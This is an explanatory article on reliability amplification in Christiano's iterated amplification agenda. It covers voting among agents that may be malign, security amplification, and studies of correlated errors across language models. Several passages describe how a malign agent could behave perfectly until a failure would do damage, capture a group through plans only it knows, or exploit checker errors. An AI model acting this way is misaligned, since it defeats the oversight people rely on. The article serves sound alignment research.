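# Reliability amplification: making a highly reliable agent out of occasionally failing ones

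## The problem and where it comes from

Reliability amplification is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their operators intend. The problem is to combine several agents that usually behave well, but have a small chance of going badly wrong, into one that goes wrong far less often and is still about as capable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed it in a blog post on 20 October 2016 and reposted the text in early 2019. He wanted a solution for a plan he was working on to build very capable AI out of weaker AI, because each round of that plan, done naively, makes failure more likely.

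### Iterated amplification

The plan is called iterated amplification. People can train an AI system by showing it what to do or rating what it did, but only on tasks they can do or judge themselves. Christiano and Amodei (2018), writing for OpenAI, present the method as a way to train systems on tasks beyond that limit, with people supervising indirectly. They had tried it only in a preliminary way.

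Each round begins with what Christiano calls capability amplification. A person receives many copies of a weak AI assistant and plenty of time, and uses them to answer questions that no single copy could answer. Christiano's *Capability amplification*, first published on 2 October 2016 and reposted on 20 January 2019, gives an example. Someone asks whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the assistant can't answer. So the person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The combination of person and assistants may use far more resources than its parts. In Christiano's setup, the assistant runs in one second and the combination gets a day.

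Waiting a day for every answer is impractical, so the round ends with distillation, in which developers train a new, fast assistant to reproduce what the slow combination does. The new assistant will usually be somewhat worse than the combination but better than the old assistant. The person then gets many copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter of the AI safety textbook from the French organisation CeSIA, compares distillation to training a small student model to mimic a large teacher. It also lists accumulating errors among the method's weaknesses.

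The argument that this process is safe is an induction. If the person at the start means well, and neither amplification nor distillation introduces bad intentions, then every assistant in the sequence means well too. Christiano gave roughly this argument in March 2017, but he noted in the same text that it could fail, because an agent may be well-intentioned only with high probability, and the probability of error may grow exponentially as the induction proceeds.

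### How failures multiply

Suppose that a combined system makes ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of going bad, and that one bad decision spoils the whole. All ten are sound with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the system fails about 9.6% of the time. Christiano's post of October 2016 gives 10% for this example, which is ten times 1% and ignores cases where several decisions go bad together. The CeSIA chapter gives the exact figure.

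If we distil that system into a new assistant that fails just as often, and then combine ten of the new assistant's decisions, the result depends on a hundred of the original decisions and fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. After a third round, the system almost never works.

Starting from a much more reliable agent delays the problem by only a few rounds. With ten decisions per round, an agent that fails once in a million decisions still reaches a 63% failure probability, after six rounds instead of two. Each tenfold reduction in the original agent's failure rate adds one more round. Christiano meant this when he warned that the failure probability could quickly approach 1 even if it started out exponentially small.

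The assumption that one bad decision spoils everything is pessimistic but not unreasonable, as the solubility example shows. If the assistant had said that 200 grams of sugar dissolve in a litre, the person would have concluded that salt is more soluble, and nothing in the other answers would have revealed the mistake. A careful person would catch some errors, particularly absurd ones, but an assistant trying to mislead would avoid those.

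How much of the damage survives distillation depends on the training method. A learner that accurately imitates a system that misbehaves 9.6% of the time will misbehave just as often. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the learner according to the overseer's ratings of its actions, is less affected by such failures. Christiano points out that an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward for an action by only about 0.01, so the learner still has good reason to avoid anything seriously undesirable. But he adds that real learners solve their training problem only approximately, which leaves some chance of a bad decision, and the next round of amplification multiplies that chance. So reinforcement learning only reduces the problem, and Christiano considered reliability amplification completely necessary for plans that rely on imitation.

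### Christiano's definition

The formal version, which Christiano himself describes as crude, is about policies. A policy is a rule that fixes how an agent responds to whatever it observes, and a benign policy is one that does not act against its operator on any input. The problem then reads as follows. Given a distribution A over policies that is ε-close to a benign policy, for some ε ≪ 1, implement a distribution A⁺ over policies that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, for some δ ≪ ε. (The symbol ≪ means "much smaller than".)

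"Close" refers to total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any single event:

d(A, B) = max over events E of |A(E) − B(E)|

Christiano describes A more simply as a lottery that produces a good policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. This description is enough for nearly everything that follows. The distance between the lottery and the good policy is at most ε, so if the good policy would never cause a particular disaster, an agent drawn from A causes it with probability at most ε. The definition puts no limit on how bad the adversarial policy is.

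In the definition, "implement" has the same meaning as in capability amplification: the builder may run as many copies of A as fit within a limit such as a day, and may use any other available tools. Only the resulting agent has to be reliable, and it can be slow. The phrase "of similar capability" rules out an agent that never does anything, which would be benign but useless.

The words "on any input" mean that the chance of failure lies in which agent is drawn. A good agent is good on every input, so an agent that eventually fails was bad from the start, even if it behaved well for a long time. Christiano gives a human example in a later post, which was circulating by mid-2018. He imagines many copies of himself working together, each of them corrigible, by which he means honestly trying to help the operator and to keep the operator informed and in control. But perhaps on one day in a million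 he would feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification would combine the copies into a group that turns destructive on only one day in a billion.

He thought this was probably possible, because a large group of such copies is very unlikely to contain more than one destructive member. A group of a thousand copies contains at least one destructive member on about one day in a thousand, and two or more on about one day in two million. A single destructive member is therefore fairly ordinary in a group that size, and success depends on whether the sound members can keep it from steering the result.

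Security amplification is the companion problem of making it harder to find inputs on which an agent consistently fails, such as an argument that would corrupt every copy of Christiano who read it.

### What redundancy achieves in ordinary computing

Engineers have long had a recipe for unreliable components: run the computation three times and take the majority answer. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong only when at least two runs fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3ε²(1 − ε), and all three fail with probability ε³. The sum is

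3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 1% this is 0.0298%, or about one failure in 3,400. Using three agents instead of one cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty. The factor grows as ε shrinks, because the new rate depends on the square of the old one. If each agent fails once in a million times, the trio fails about three times in a trillion. If reliability amplification were this simple, Christiano's target of one day in a billion would be easy to reach.

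Squaring the failure rate more than offsets the multiplication of failures described above. Suppose that in each round, the designers take the majority of three independent runs for every decision before combining ten decisions into one.

| Rounds of combining ten decisions | Failure rate without voting | Failure rate with a majority of three at every round | Original runs needed, without and with voting |
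|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.30% | 10 and 30 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.027% | 100 and 900 |
| 3 | 99.996% | 0.0002% | 1,000 and 27,000 |

With voting, the system becomes more reliable as it grows, but only if the failure rate starts below about 3.5%. Above that, the ten chances to fail outweigh the benefit of the vote, and the system gets worse with each round of voting and combining. Larger votes would raise the threshold but require more computation. Distillation would keep the computation from compounding as it does in the last column, since each new assistant is fast again.

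All these figures depend on the assumptions that the runs fail independently and that the successful runs give the same answer, so that there is a majority to count. Both assumptions are natural for a circuit that adds two numbers.

### The account in Zhu's FAQ

Many readers learned about reliability amplification from Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, published on 1 July 2018. Zhu wrote it after long discussions with Christiano, who had no major disagreements with it. Zhu raises the problem in reply to a sceptical question about why we should trust a large collection of agents just because a single agent is aligned.

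Zhu concedes that a collection of agents can go wrong even when no individual agent does. In one example, an operator wants more revenue for YouTube, one group of agents proposes raising the number of views as a subgoal, and another group competently raises it by counting every view three times. In another, a strange and compelling argument makes a group of aligned agents "go insane". Zhu notes that Christiano considers reliability amplification and security amplification important for preserving alignment, but says that how to preserve it robustly is still an open question. Neither approach obviously helps with the YouTube case. No agent there has malfunctioned, so replacing each one with a more reliable version would presumably produce the same triple counting.

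In the FAQ, reliability amplification means taking agents that answer a question correctly some of the time, say 80%, and aggregating them so that they answer correctly with arbitrarily high probability. Majority voting achieves this when the agents are independent and the question has one right answer. Three agents who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and eleven produce one 98.8% of the time.

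The FAQ also connects reliability with corrigibility. Zhu raises the worry that goals get distorted as they pass down a chain of delegation, so that an assistant a hundred layers down pursues a goal the operator never wanted. Christiano's answer is to aim for corrigible agents, which check with their overseers when they are unsure what the operator would approve of. He supports this approach with the intuitions that corrigibility has a simple core which people could impart to an AI system, and that somewhat corrigible agents will want to become more so.

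Even if both are right, someone has to verify that each newly distilled agent is corrigible. In Zhu's description of the plan, the amplified system randomly audits the new agent's reasoning and very severely punishes any subversion it finds. According to the FAQ, if those evaluations are unreliable, nobody can trust them to ensure that the new agent is corrigible, and an agent that "goes insane" does not stay corrigible either. The point about averaged rewards makes this somewhat less worrying, because occasional random errors in the audits would barely change what the new agent learns. It would be much more serious if the audits missed the same kind of deception every time.

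Zhu's 80% example makes the problem look easier than it is. The FAQ describes agents that give correct or incorrect answers, whereas Christiano's definition describes agents that may be malign. The definition is easier in one respect, because ε can start out very small, while a 20% failure rate is so high that a vote of three only about halves it. In most other respects it is harder, because a malign agent, unlike one that is merely mistaken, can work to get its bad answer adopted. It can choose the proposal most likely to win the vote, argue for it, and behave perfectly until it gets a question where a failure would do real damage.

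Even sound agents may fail to produce a majority. They will agree on the solubility of salt, but three of them asked to draft a treaty or plan a research project may return three different, acceptable proposals. Christiano therefore treats reducing the failure probability from ε to the order of ε² as the best case, available when two sound agents can always reach the right consensus. He proposes having three agents talk before they vote on one another's suggestions.

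## Christiano's case for deliberation and voting

Christiano's solution combines the redundancy used in ordinary computing with deliberation. He thought this was the only very natural way to do reliability amplification, and admitted he wasn't sure what else to try if no version of it worked.

### Three agents and a vote

For a single decision, the designer draws three agents from the distribution and lets them talk, and then each agent proposes an action. The three then hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of proposals. The group takes the action with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.

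Suppose that each agent is bad with probability ε = 1%. In 97.03% of draws all three agents are good, so a good agent proposed the winning action. In 0.03% of draws at least two are bad, and Christiano accepts failure in these draws because two bad agents can outvote the third. The value of the scheme therefore depends on the remaining 2.94% of draws, in which exactly one agent is bad.

Voting helps only if the good agents can tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose that every agent approves its own proposal and that the bad agent approves nothing else. If the two good agents approve each other's proposals and reject the bad agent's, each good proposal gets two approvals and the bad one gets one, so the bad agent loses. If the good agents can't judge proposals and cautiously approve only their own, all three proposals tie and the bad agent wins a third of the time. If the good agents approve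 everything, the bad proposal gets three approvals and the others get two each, so the bad agent always wins. The group then fails almost 3% of the time, about three times as often as a single agent.

Christiano hopes that good agents are better than chance at recognising one another, or at least good actions. They needn't be perfect. If each good agent independently approves the other good agent's proposal 90% of the time and the bad agent's 10% of the time, the bad agent wins about 8% of these votes.

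### How much the vote gains

Let q be the chance that a lone bad agent gets its way. If we count every group with two or more bad agents as a failure, the group fails with probability

3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³

The first term is the probability of drawing exactly one bad agent, multiplied by q. The rest is the probability of drawing two or three bad ones, the same expression as for an ordinary majority vote.

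Picking one of the three proposals at random amounts to using a single agent, so the failure rate stays at 1%. (The formula gives 1.01% for q = 1/3 because it counts every group with two bad agents as a failure, although a random pick would sometimes land on the good one.) The failure rate falls to about 0.32% with q = 0.1 and to about 0.03% with q = 0. Any q below about a third is an improvement, which is why Christiano could say that even a modest ability to recognise good proposals would help.

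How much it helps with very reliable agents is another matter. The table gives the factor by which the vote makes failure rarer.

| Failure probability of one agent | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.1 | 17 | 34 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 33 | 3,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 33 | 330,000 |

As ε shrinks, groups with two bad agents become so rare that almost all failures come from groups with one bad agent. These groups contribute about 3qε to the failure rate, which is proportional to ε, so the improvement levels off at a factor of 1/(3q). The gain keeps growing only if q is zero or shrinks along with ε. Christiano thought a constant-factor gain was more likely, because good agents would be imperfect at reaching agreement and spotting bad proposals. He hoped the constant could be very good.

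The designer can compound a constant-factor improvement by treating each group of three as a single agent and combining three such groups. If Christiano's copies of himself each turn destructive on one day in a million, and q is 0.1 at every level, six levels of voting bring the rate below one day in a billion, using 3⁶ = 729 copies. With q = 0, three copies would do better than that. Assuming that q stays at 0.1 is optimistic, though, because the voters at higher levels are whole groups, and a group that one bad member has captured may argue more persuasively than that member could alone.

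### Decisions that build on one another

So far the agents have had only one decision to make. Christiano explains why, in a longer task, holding a new vote for every action can fail even when all three agents start out behaving correctly.

Suppose the best approach is to form a plan at the start and spend the following steps carrying it out. Three good agents asked to write a large program might each have a different design in mind and propose a first piece of code that fits it. The group votes for one piece, and from then on it depends on the agent that proposed it. If that agent later fails, the other two may notice, but they can't continue because they don't know the rest of the design.

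A bad agent could exploit this by behaving perfectly in the first vote. Its design looks as good as the others, so the group picks it a third of the time. The bad agent can then do damage once the work depends on knowledge only it has. If the others can then only follow it, q is back at one third and the group is no more reliable than one agent.

Christiano's remedy is to have the agents share more than the action. The group must be able to form a consensus version of any private plan or understanding that one agent could form, and this version must serve the same purpose. Then if one agent fails, the others can carry on from the shared plan. A weaker condition would also be enough, in which two of the agents share a plan and the third, without sharing it, can judge between them if they later disagree.

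This requires much more of the agents than voting does. An agent only has to recognise that a design is good to vote for it, but it has to understand the design about as well as its inventor to take over halfway. Written notes help, but they may leave out why the inventor rejected the alternatives, which matters when something unexpected happens.

Christiano wrote the voting scheme into code in his *alba* repository. ALBA was his name for a candidate method of training an aligned reinforcement learner, and the repository implements it as a program with stand-ins for the powerful AI. The program holds its approval vote just before the step in which an agent answers a question by asking fresh copies of itself subquestions. Adding the vote let Christiano move one item from his list of things that would fail to his list of things that needed improvement. But in the repository's introduction he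 still warned of "deal-breaking problems" and said that the system definitely wouldn't be aligned if someone used it with powerful AI. The code makes the proposal more precise, but we can't use it to learn how often a bad agent would win the vote.

### Paying for reliability with capability

In ordinary computing, a majority vote of three takes three times the computation. Christiano's agents also lose some capability, because arguing about proposals and criticising one another's choices leaves them less time to think about their own. He wasn't sure anything could make up for this loss.

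The plan therefore alternates between capability amplification, which makes the agent more capable but less reliable, and reliability amplification, which does the reverse. Whether the agent can improve in both respects depends on how the gains from each step compare with the losses from the other.

The easy case is q = 0. Suppose that a reliability step removes as much capability as five capability steps add, so that six capability steps more than make up for it, and that each capability step makes failure ten times more likely. The reliability step turns ε into about 3ε², and the six capability steps then multiply that by a million, giving 3,000,000ε². This is smaller than ε as long as ε is below one in three million. Other numbers would change the threshold, but a threshold would always exist, because the number of capability steps needed doesn't depend on ε and the benefit of squaring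 keeps growing as ε shrinks. Christiano concluded that with any better-than-proportional reduction in failure, combining the two kinds of step seems almost guaranteed to work.

With a constant-factor gain there is no such guarantee, and the costs decide the outcome. Christiano's condition uses four quantities:

- Δ′ is the capability that one capability step adds.
- R′ is the factor by which that step makes failure likelier.
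- Δ is the capability that one reliability step costs.
- R is the factor by which that step makes failure rarer.

Suppose that the plan uses n capability steps and m reliability steps. The failure rate ends where it began if Rᵐ = R′ⁿ, which means that m/n = log R′ / log R. The agent is more capable at the end if nΔ′ > mΔ. Putting the two together gives the condition

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability gained. Reliability is on a logarithmic scale because its gains and losses multiply.

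For example, suppose a capability step makes failure 10 times more likely, as when ten decisions combine into one, and a reliability step makes it 3.1 times rarer, the figure above for ε = 1% and q = 0.1. Since log 10 / log 3.1 is about 2.04, each capability step needs about two reliability steps to hold the failure rate steady. The plan then makes progress only if one capability step adds more than twice as much capability as one reliability step loses. If the good agents were better judges, so that q = 0.01 and each reliability step made failure 17 times rarer, five reliability steps would offset six capability steps.

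Christiano called the condition quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing. He also required the capability step to be efficient enough for developers to use it in training. It is hard to judge the condition more definitely, because it treats capability as something that steps add and subtract in fixed amounts, and he gave no way to measure those amounts. He noted that the reliability of the human at the start and of the learning procedure limits how far reliability can improve.

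### Whether a separate step is necessary

Reliability amplification is worthwhile only if the rest of the plan doesn't already keep failures rare. Christiano thought the rest of the plan wouldn't do so when the new assistant learns by imitation, even if reinforcement learning is mixed in. A designer could instead look for a form of capability amplification that doesn't lower reliability, but Christiano considered that strictly harder than reliability amplification and preferred to work on capability and reliability separately.

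The case for a separate step is weaker with pure reinforcement learning, because an overseer's 1% failure rate shifts rewards by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a malicious overseer replaces the honest one in a random 1% of ratings, it can reverse the learner's preference between two actions only when their honest rewards differ by less than about 0.01. The learner may therefore choose a slightly inferior action, but the malicious ratings give it no incentive to choose a terrible one.

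Recent work on training language models supports this for random errors. In this training, an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, marks each of the model's answers and is often wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises the checker's errors in a single number, J, which is 1 minus the rate at which it passes wrong answers minus the rate at which it fails right ones. J is also the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. The theory predicts that errors mainly slow learning as long as J is positive, and experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors found the boundary at J = 0, as predicted. A checker that errs at random 1% of the time in each direction has J = 0.98, far above that boundary.

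Errors that a learner can exploit are far more dangerous than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews research on such errors, concludes that the damage depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Random errors mostly delay learning, but errors the model can exploit stall its progress or make its performance collapse. The evidence for this is strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere. For example, an overseer who always approves the same 1% of bad answers looks 99% reliable at first. Once the learner discovers those answers, it has no reason to give any others, and the overseer is then wrong nearly all the time. Christiano's argument about the 0.01 holds for an overseer who fails at random, but doesn't cover one who always approves the same bad answers.

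Even if failures are random, imperfect learning could make the extra step necessary. Experiments could measure how often a trained system would fail.

### The Farlamp project

Richard Möhn, a programmer in Japan, started a project with funding from Christiano called Farlamp, for "failures in RL-based amplification", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. According to *Announcing the Farlamp project*, it aimed to find out under what conditions amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and so whether the plan always needs explicit reliability amplification.

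Möhn started from the system that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei presented in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It learned to solve algorithmic problems by combining its own answers to easier subproblems, with no outside reward. The learning was supervised, so the system trained on example answers, as in imitation. Möhn planned to make the overseer fail on purpose and observe how often this made the trained system fail. He would then convert the system to reinforcement learning, repeat the experiment and write a paper comparing the two versions.

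He reported the first experiments in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, where SupAmp is his name for the supervised version. He kept the model, data and tasks small so that he could understand the code and fix mistakes quickly, and he acknowledged that this limited what he could learn. He was encouraged that the trained model became more reliable than the overseer it learned from. The other results either confirmed his understanding of the code or were useless because of his mistakes.

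The encouraging result came from supervised learning, though Christiano thought a separate step was completely necessary for a similar kind of training. Training may have in effect taken a majority vote over the examples. If an overseer answers a question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are scattered, the correct answer is still the most common one in the training data, and a model that learns to give the most common answer will fail less often than the overseer. This works for algorithmic problems, which have one right answer, but it provides little evidence about tasks with many acceptable answers or agents that choose when to fail.

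The project ended before Möhn could answer its question. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he writes that Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and that his results weren't obviously good enough to justify more funding. Two other funders then turned him down, and he left the field in March 2020.

### Avoiding the problem in other ways

When Christiano reposted his text in 2019, a reader asked whether the step would be redundant if developers could perfectly train an agent for its worst case. Such training aims to make an agent behave acceptably on every input, for instance by searching for inputs that make it fail and training it on those. The reader also asked why an agent that sees only inputs small enough to keep it corrigible would still have a small probability of failing. Christiano repeated that a benign policy has to be benign on all inputs,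 and referred to security amplification.

Christiano's definition settles the question about redundancy, though his reply doesn't. Perfect worst-case training would make ε zero, leaving nothing to amplify. If training is imperfect, a separate amplification step could still be valuable, because very low failure rates are so hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a billion draws, a tester needs about three billion draws without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, about three million are enough, and the six levels of voting described earlier would provide the remaining thousandfold reduction if q really is 0.1. These figures all assume that testing would reveal a bad agent, but it might not reveal an adversarial one.

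Another reader suggested amplifying only once, so that failures don't compound over many rounds. If an agent fails once in a million decisions, a round that combines ten decisions would fail about once in 100,000, which may be acceptable. But the agent's capability would be limited to what a single round provides.

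## The objection that copies share their errors

Voting helps only if the voters make mistakes on different occasions. When Christiano reposted his text in 2019, one reader objected that the scheme assumed this: "You can't take 3 identical agents and combine them usefully." Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who edited the weekly Alignment Newsletter, wrote that if an agent is very likely to fail on some questions, "this scheme actually hurts us, amplifying the failure probability on those questions."

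Christiano's answer relied on his definition, which requires a benign policy to be benign on every input. If every agent reliably fails on some question, however rare, the agents aren't close to a benign policy, and the definition doesn't apply to them. Reliability amplification covers only random failures, while security amplification must handle failures that an input causes in every copy.

Shah still found it puzzling that a failure could be unrelated to what the agent had read. A week later, he wrote in his newsletter summary of security amplification that the same confusion still applied.

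Such failures may come from the randomness in how a language model writes. It picks each word partly by chance, so the same model may answer a question well a thousand times and badly once. For failures of this kind, three runs of one model count as three independent agents. Failures may also come from training. If a training run has a small chance of producing a model with bad intentions, all runs of the resulting model share the same outcome, and developers would have to train separate models to get independent agents. Whether three agents are independent can therefore depend on the kind of failure.

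### Equal averages, unequal benefits

Whether voting will help depends on more than an agent's average failure rate. In each row of the table below, a single agent fails 1% of the time on average, and the group fails if most of its members do.

| When one agent fails | One agent | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every input | 1% | 0.03% | under one in a billion |
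| 10% of the time on one input in 10 | 1% | 0.28% | 0.003% |
| 50% of the time on one input in 50 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% of the time on one input in 90 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.11% |
| Always, on one input in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A majority vote reduces failures on inputs where one agent fails less than half the time, and increases them where it fails more often than that. If one agent fails on an input 90% of the time, the group fails on it 97.2% of the time, and if one input in 90 is like that, the average failure rate rises to 1.08%. Adding voters makes this worse, because a larger vote is more likely to return the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

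The last row is dangerous if someone can choose the input, even though voting changes nothing there. They will choose an input that always causes a failure, and then both the single agent and the group will fail every time.

### Security amplification

Christiano published his proposal for such inputs on 26 October 2016, six days after the one on reliability. He measured security by how hard it is to find a bad input, because a search for whatever earns the most human approval is likely to find inputs on which human judgement fails, even if those inputs are very rare.

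His method, called meta-execution, splits up the input so that no copy of the agent sees all of it. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a separate copy holds each word and answers questions about it. Other copies build up the meaning from descriptions such as "the sentence with this list of words". The group can then understand the sentence without any copy reading the phrase.

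Breaking everything down into basic questions makes the group safer if even the simplest attack on one agent is more complex than those questions. An input complicated enough to contain an attack then gets split into pieces too simple to contain one. Christiano suggested checking the simple questions by brute force. He estimated that ten people could write about two million a year, and that a little deliberate searching would find attacks ten to a thousand times faster than random sampling. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

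The group loses some of its abilities as a result. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group might have to consult a French dictionary because no member knows French any more. Christiano was prepared to accept this loss as long as the group could still learn to use outside information, including human expertise.

Random behaviour can also improve security. Shah describes an agent that writes many wordings of a subquestion and picks one at random. If only one wording in ten triggers a failure, an agent that would always have used that wording now fails 10% of the time. Reliability amplification can then lower the rate to 2.8% by taking the majority answer from three independently chosen wordings. Christiano likewise hoped that reliability amplification would remove whatever small chance of failure was left after security amplification.

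Christiano later added a note to his post saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but meta-execution on its own clearly couldn't work. One critic had pointed out that meta-execution may protect each agent while leaving the whole system vulnerable, because copies that pass pieces of text to one another can in principle carry out any computation. If so, a hostile input could perhaps get the group to run a harmful procedure without any copy reading anything alarming. There was little discussion after that. A later reader searched LessWrong for both terms and found one passing reference in three years. Christiano's reply to the independence objection is therefore true by definition, but solving the harder part of the problem still depends on a method that doesn't yet exist.

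### Errors that every copy inherits

Copies can also share an error because they all learned it from the same source. The forum author lucarade argued that iterated amplification would fail to produce a corrigible agent even if reliability amplification and security amplification both worked as intended. Lucarade granted that voting will almost certainly remove an error that sound agents can recognise. But a newly distilled assistant may contain a small error that those agents can't recognise. The next round would then use thousands of copies with the same error, and the next assistant would learn from their combined work.

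Lucarade expected such hidden errors because a distilled assistant sees only what the person and the older assistants did, not the memories behind the person's decisions, so it attributes those decisions to whatever it can see. It learns to act corrigibly in familiar situations without acquiring the concept of corrigibility, and each new assistant imitates a slightly distorted version of the one before. In round ten, the vote rejects departures from round ten's standard, but it can't restore the standard of round one because none of the copies has it. The person still has that standard, but lucarade argued that requiring the person to verify all the output would allow only very limited gains in capability.

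This is a good objection to relying on voting alone. Christiano's definition measures how far the agents are from a benign policy. If the policy the sound agents share is slightly wrong, having more of them vote brings the group closer to that wrong policy.

How much harm this does depends on whether successive rounds err in the same direction. Lucarade compared the process to a random walk with extremely small steps. After a hundred rounds of errors in unrelated directions, the group would typically be about ten steps from where it began. If every round erred in the same direction, for example towards telling overseers what they want to hear, it would be a hundred steps away. Lucarade didn't estimate the size of a step, and presented hidden errors as fatal only in combination with four other problems, such as scarce training data and a world that changes after training. Christiano regarded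 the loss of information as a general problem of learning, outside the scope of his plan, which may be a fair way to divide up the work, though the plan still depends on someone solving that problem.

### A million steps without an error

Researchers have since tested how independent language models' errors are. Their experiments measured ordinary mistakes and included no agents trying to do harm, so the results apply to Christiano's malign agents only by analogy.

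Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report the most impressive success for voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had almost always failed beyond five or six discs.

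For each move, the researchers made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The model made a mistake roughly once in a thousand steps, so without voting the full solution would have contained about a thousand mistakes.

Instead of fixing the number of voters in advance, the system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose that each response is right with probability p and, as the worst case, that all wrong responses give the same wrong answer. If the responses are independent, the right answer wins with probability

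pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9%, raising the required lead from two votes to three cuts the error rate per step from about one in a million to about one in a billion, and raises the chance of a perfect solution from about 35% to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes (k = 3), and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

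The formula doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake at the same step. To check this beforehand, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. Each run should have contained about ten mistakes, so this rules out heavy sharing of errors. It doesn't rule out a small fraction of steps where the model repeatedly fails, because zero shared errors in 10,000 steps is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, or about 300 steps in the full puzzle.

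The full run had some shared errors. If all errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. Counting very long responses produced many more such steps, especially if software repaired badly formatted answers first. Responses longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model got confused early and then argued in circles. The system therefore discarded long and badly formatted responses and asked again, which removed some but not all of the shared errors.

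One step took 18 rounds of voting. In the sample responses for the two wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disc on a peg for the top one, and so proposed the same illegal move. But it wrote the resulting position differently in each response, so they counted as different answers and split the wrong votes. The right answer was the most common one anyway, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples. If a wrong answer had been the most common at even one of the million steps, the system would probably have failed there, and a larger k would have made failure more likely.

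Here the voters used the same model and the same prompt, and their errors were still close to independent. This is probably because the model could do every step and only occasionally made a mistake. For tasks where that isn't so, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, much like the random wording in security amplification.

### Where copies and different models fail together

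Copies of a model can also share nearly all their failures. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, had one agent hand its work to another in 18,000 test missions and scored both with fixed rules. When both agents were instances of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If the two failed equally often, each failed on about 95% of the missions where the other did.

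In this handoff, the second agent received the first one's work, so some of the joint failures may have come from a mistake that the first agent passed on. Voters who answer separately would avoid those failures. But the handoff can't be the whole explanation, because joint failure became significantly less common when the researchers replaced the second agent with a different model. Once the models differed, it made no significant difference whether they also came from different companies.

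Shared failures limit how much voting can improve reliability. If an agent fails with probability ε and a fraction c of its failures are shared by all copies, the group fails at least cε of the time, however many copies vote. With c = 10%, voting can make failure at most ten times rarer. With c = 95%, it could lower the failure rate by only about 5%.

Different models also make overlapping errors, so using them instead of copies may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Some of this agreement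 may come from tempting wrong options, but the effect on a vote is the same. If four of ten voters are right and the other six split evenly among three wrong answers, the right answer wins by four votes to two, but if five of those six choose the same wrong answer, the right answer loses by five votes to four.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when they were wrong. More accurate models did too, even across companies and architectures, which means that better models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to make the same ones. Shared errors also affect models that judge others' work, as Christiano's agents must do when they vote on proposals. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

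If errors were independent, voting would work well even among mediocre models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly and the worst 57.7%.

A vote among fifteen models as weak as the worst one would still choose the right answer about 95% of the time if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. A real vote would do worse if the models missed the same questions and, like those Kim and colleagues studied, tended to choose the same wrong answers. A model that has never learned a point of Colombian law can't supply it by answering again, and other models may not have learned it either. The Towers of Hanoi prompt, by contrast, contained everything the model needed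 to know.

How far this applies to malign agents depends on where the malice comes from. Christiano's copy who turns destructive on one day in a million resembles the model that occasionally misplaces a disc, so voting among copies could work well against him. If the malice came from training, every copy would have it, and the designer would need separately trained models. Such models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions, which is a reason to doubt that their malice would be fully independent, but only weak evidence that they would share intentions.

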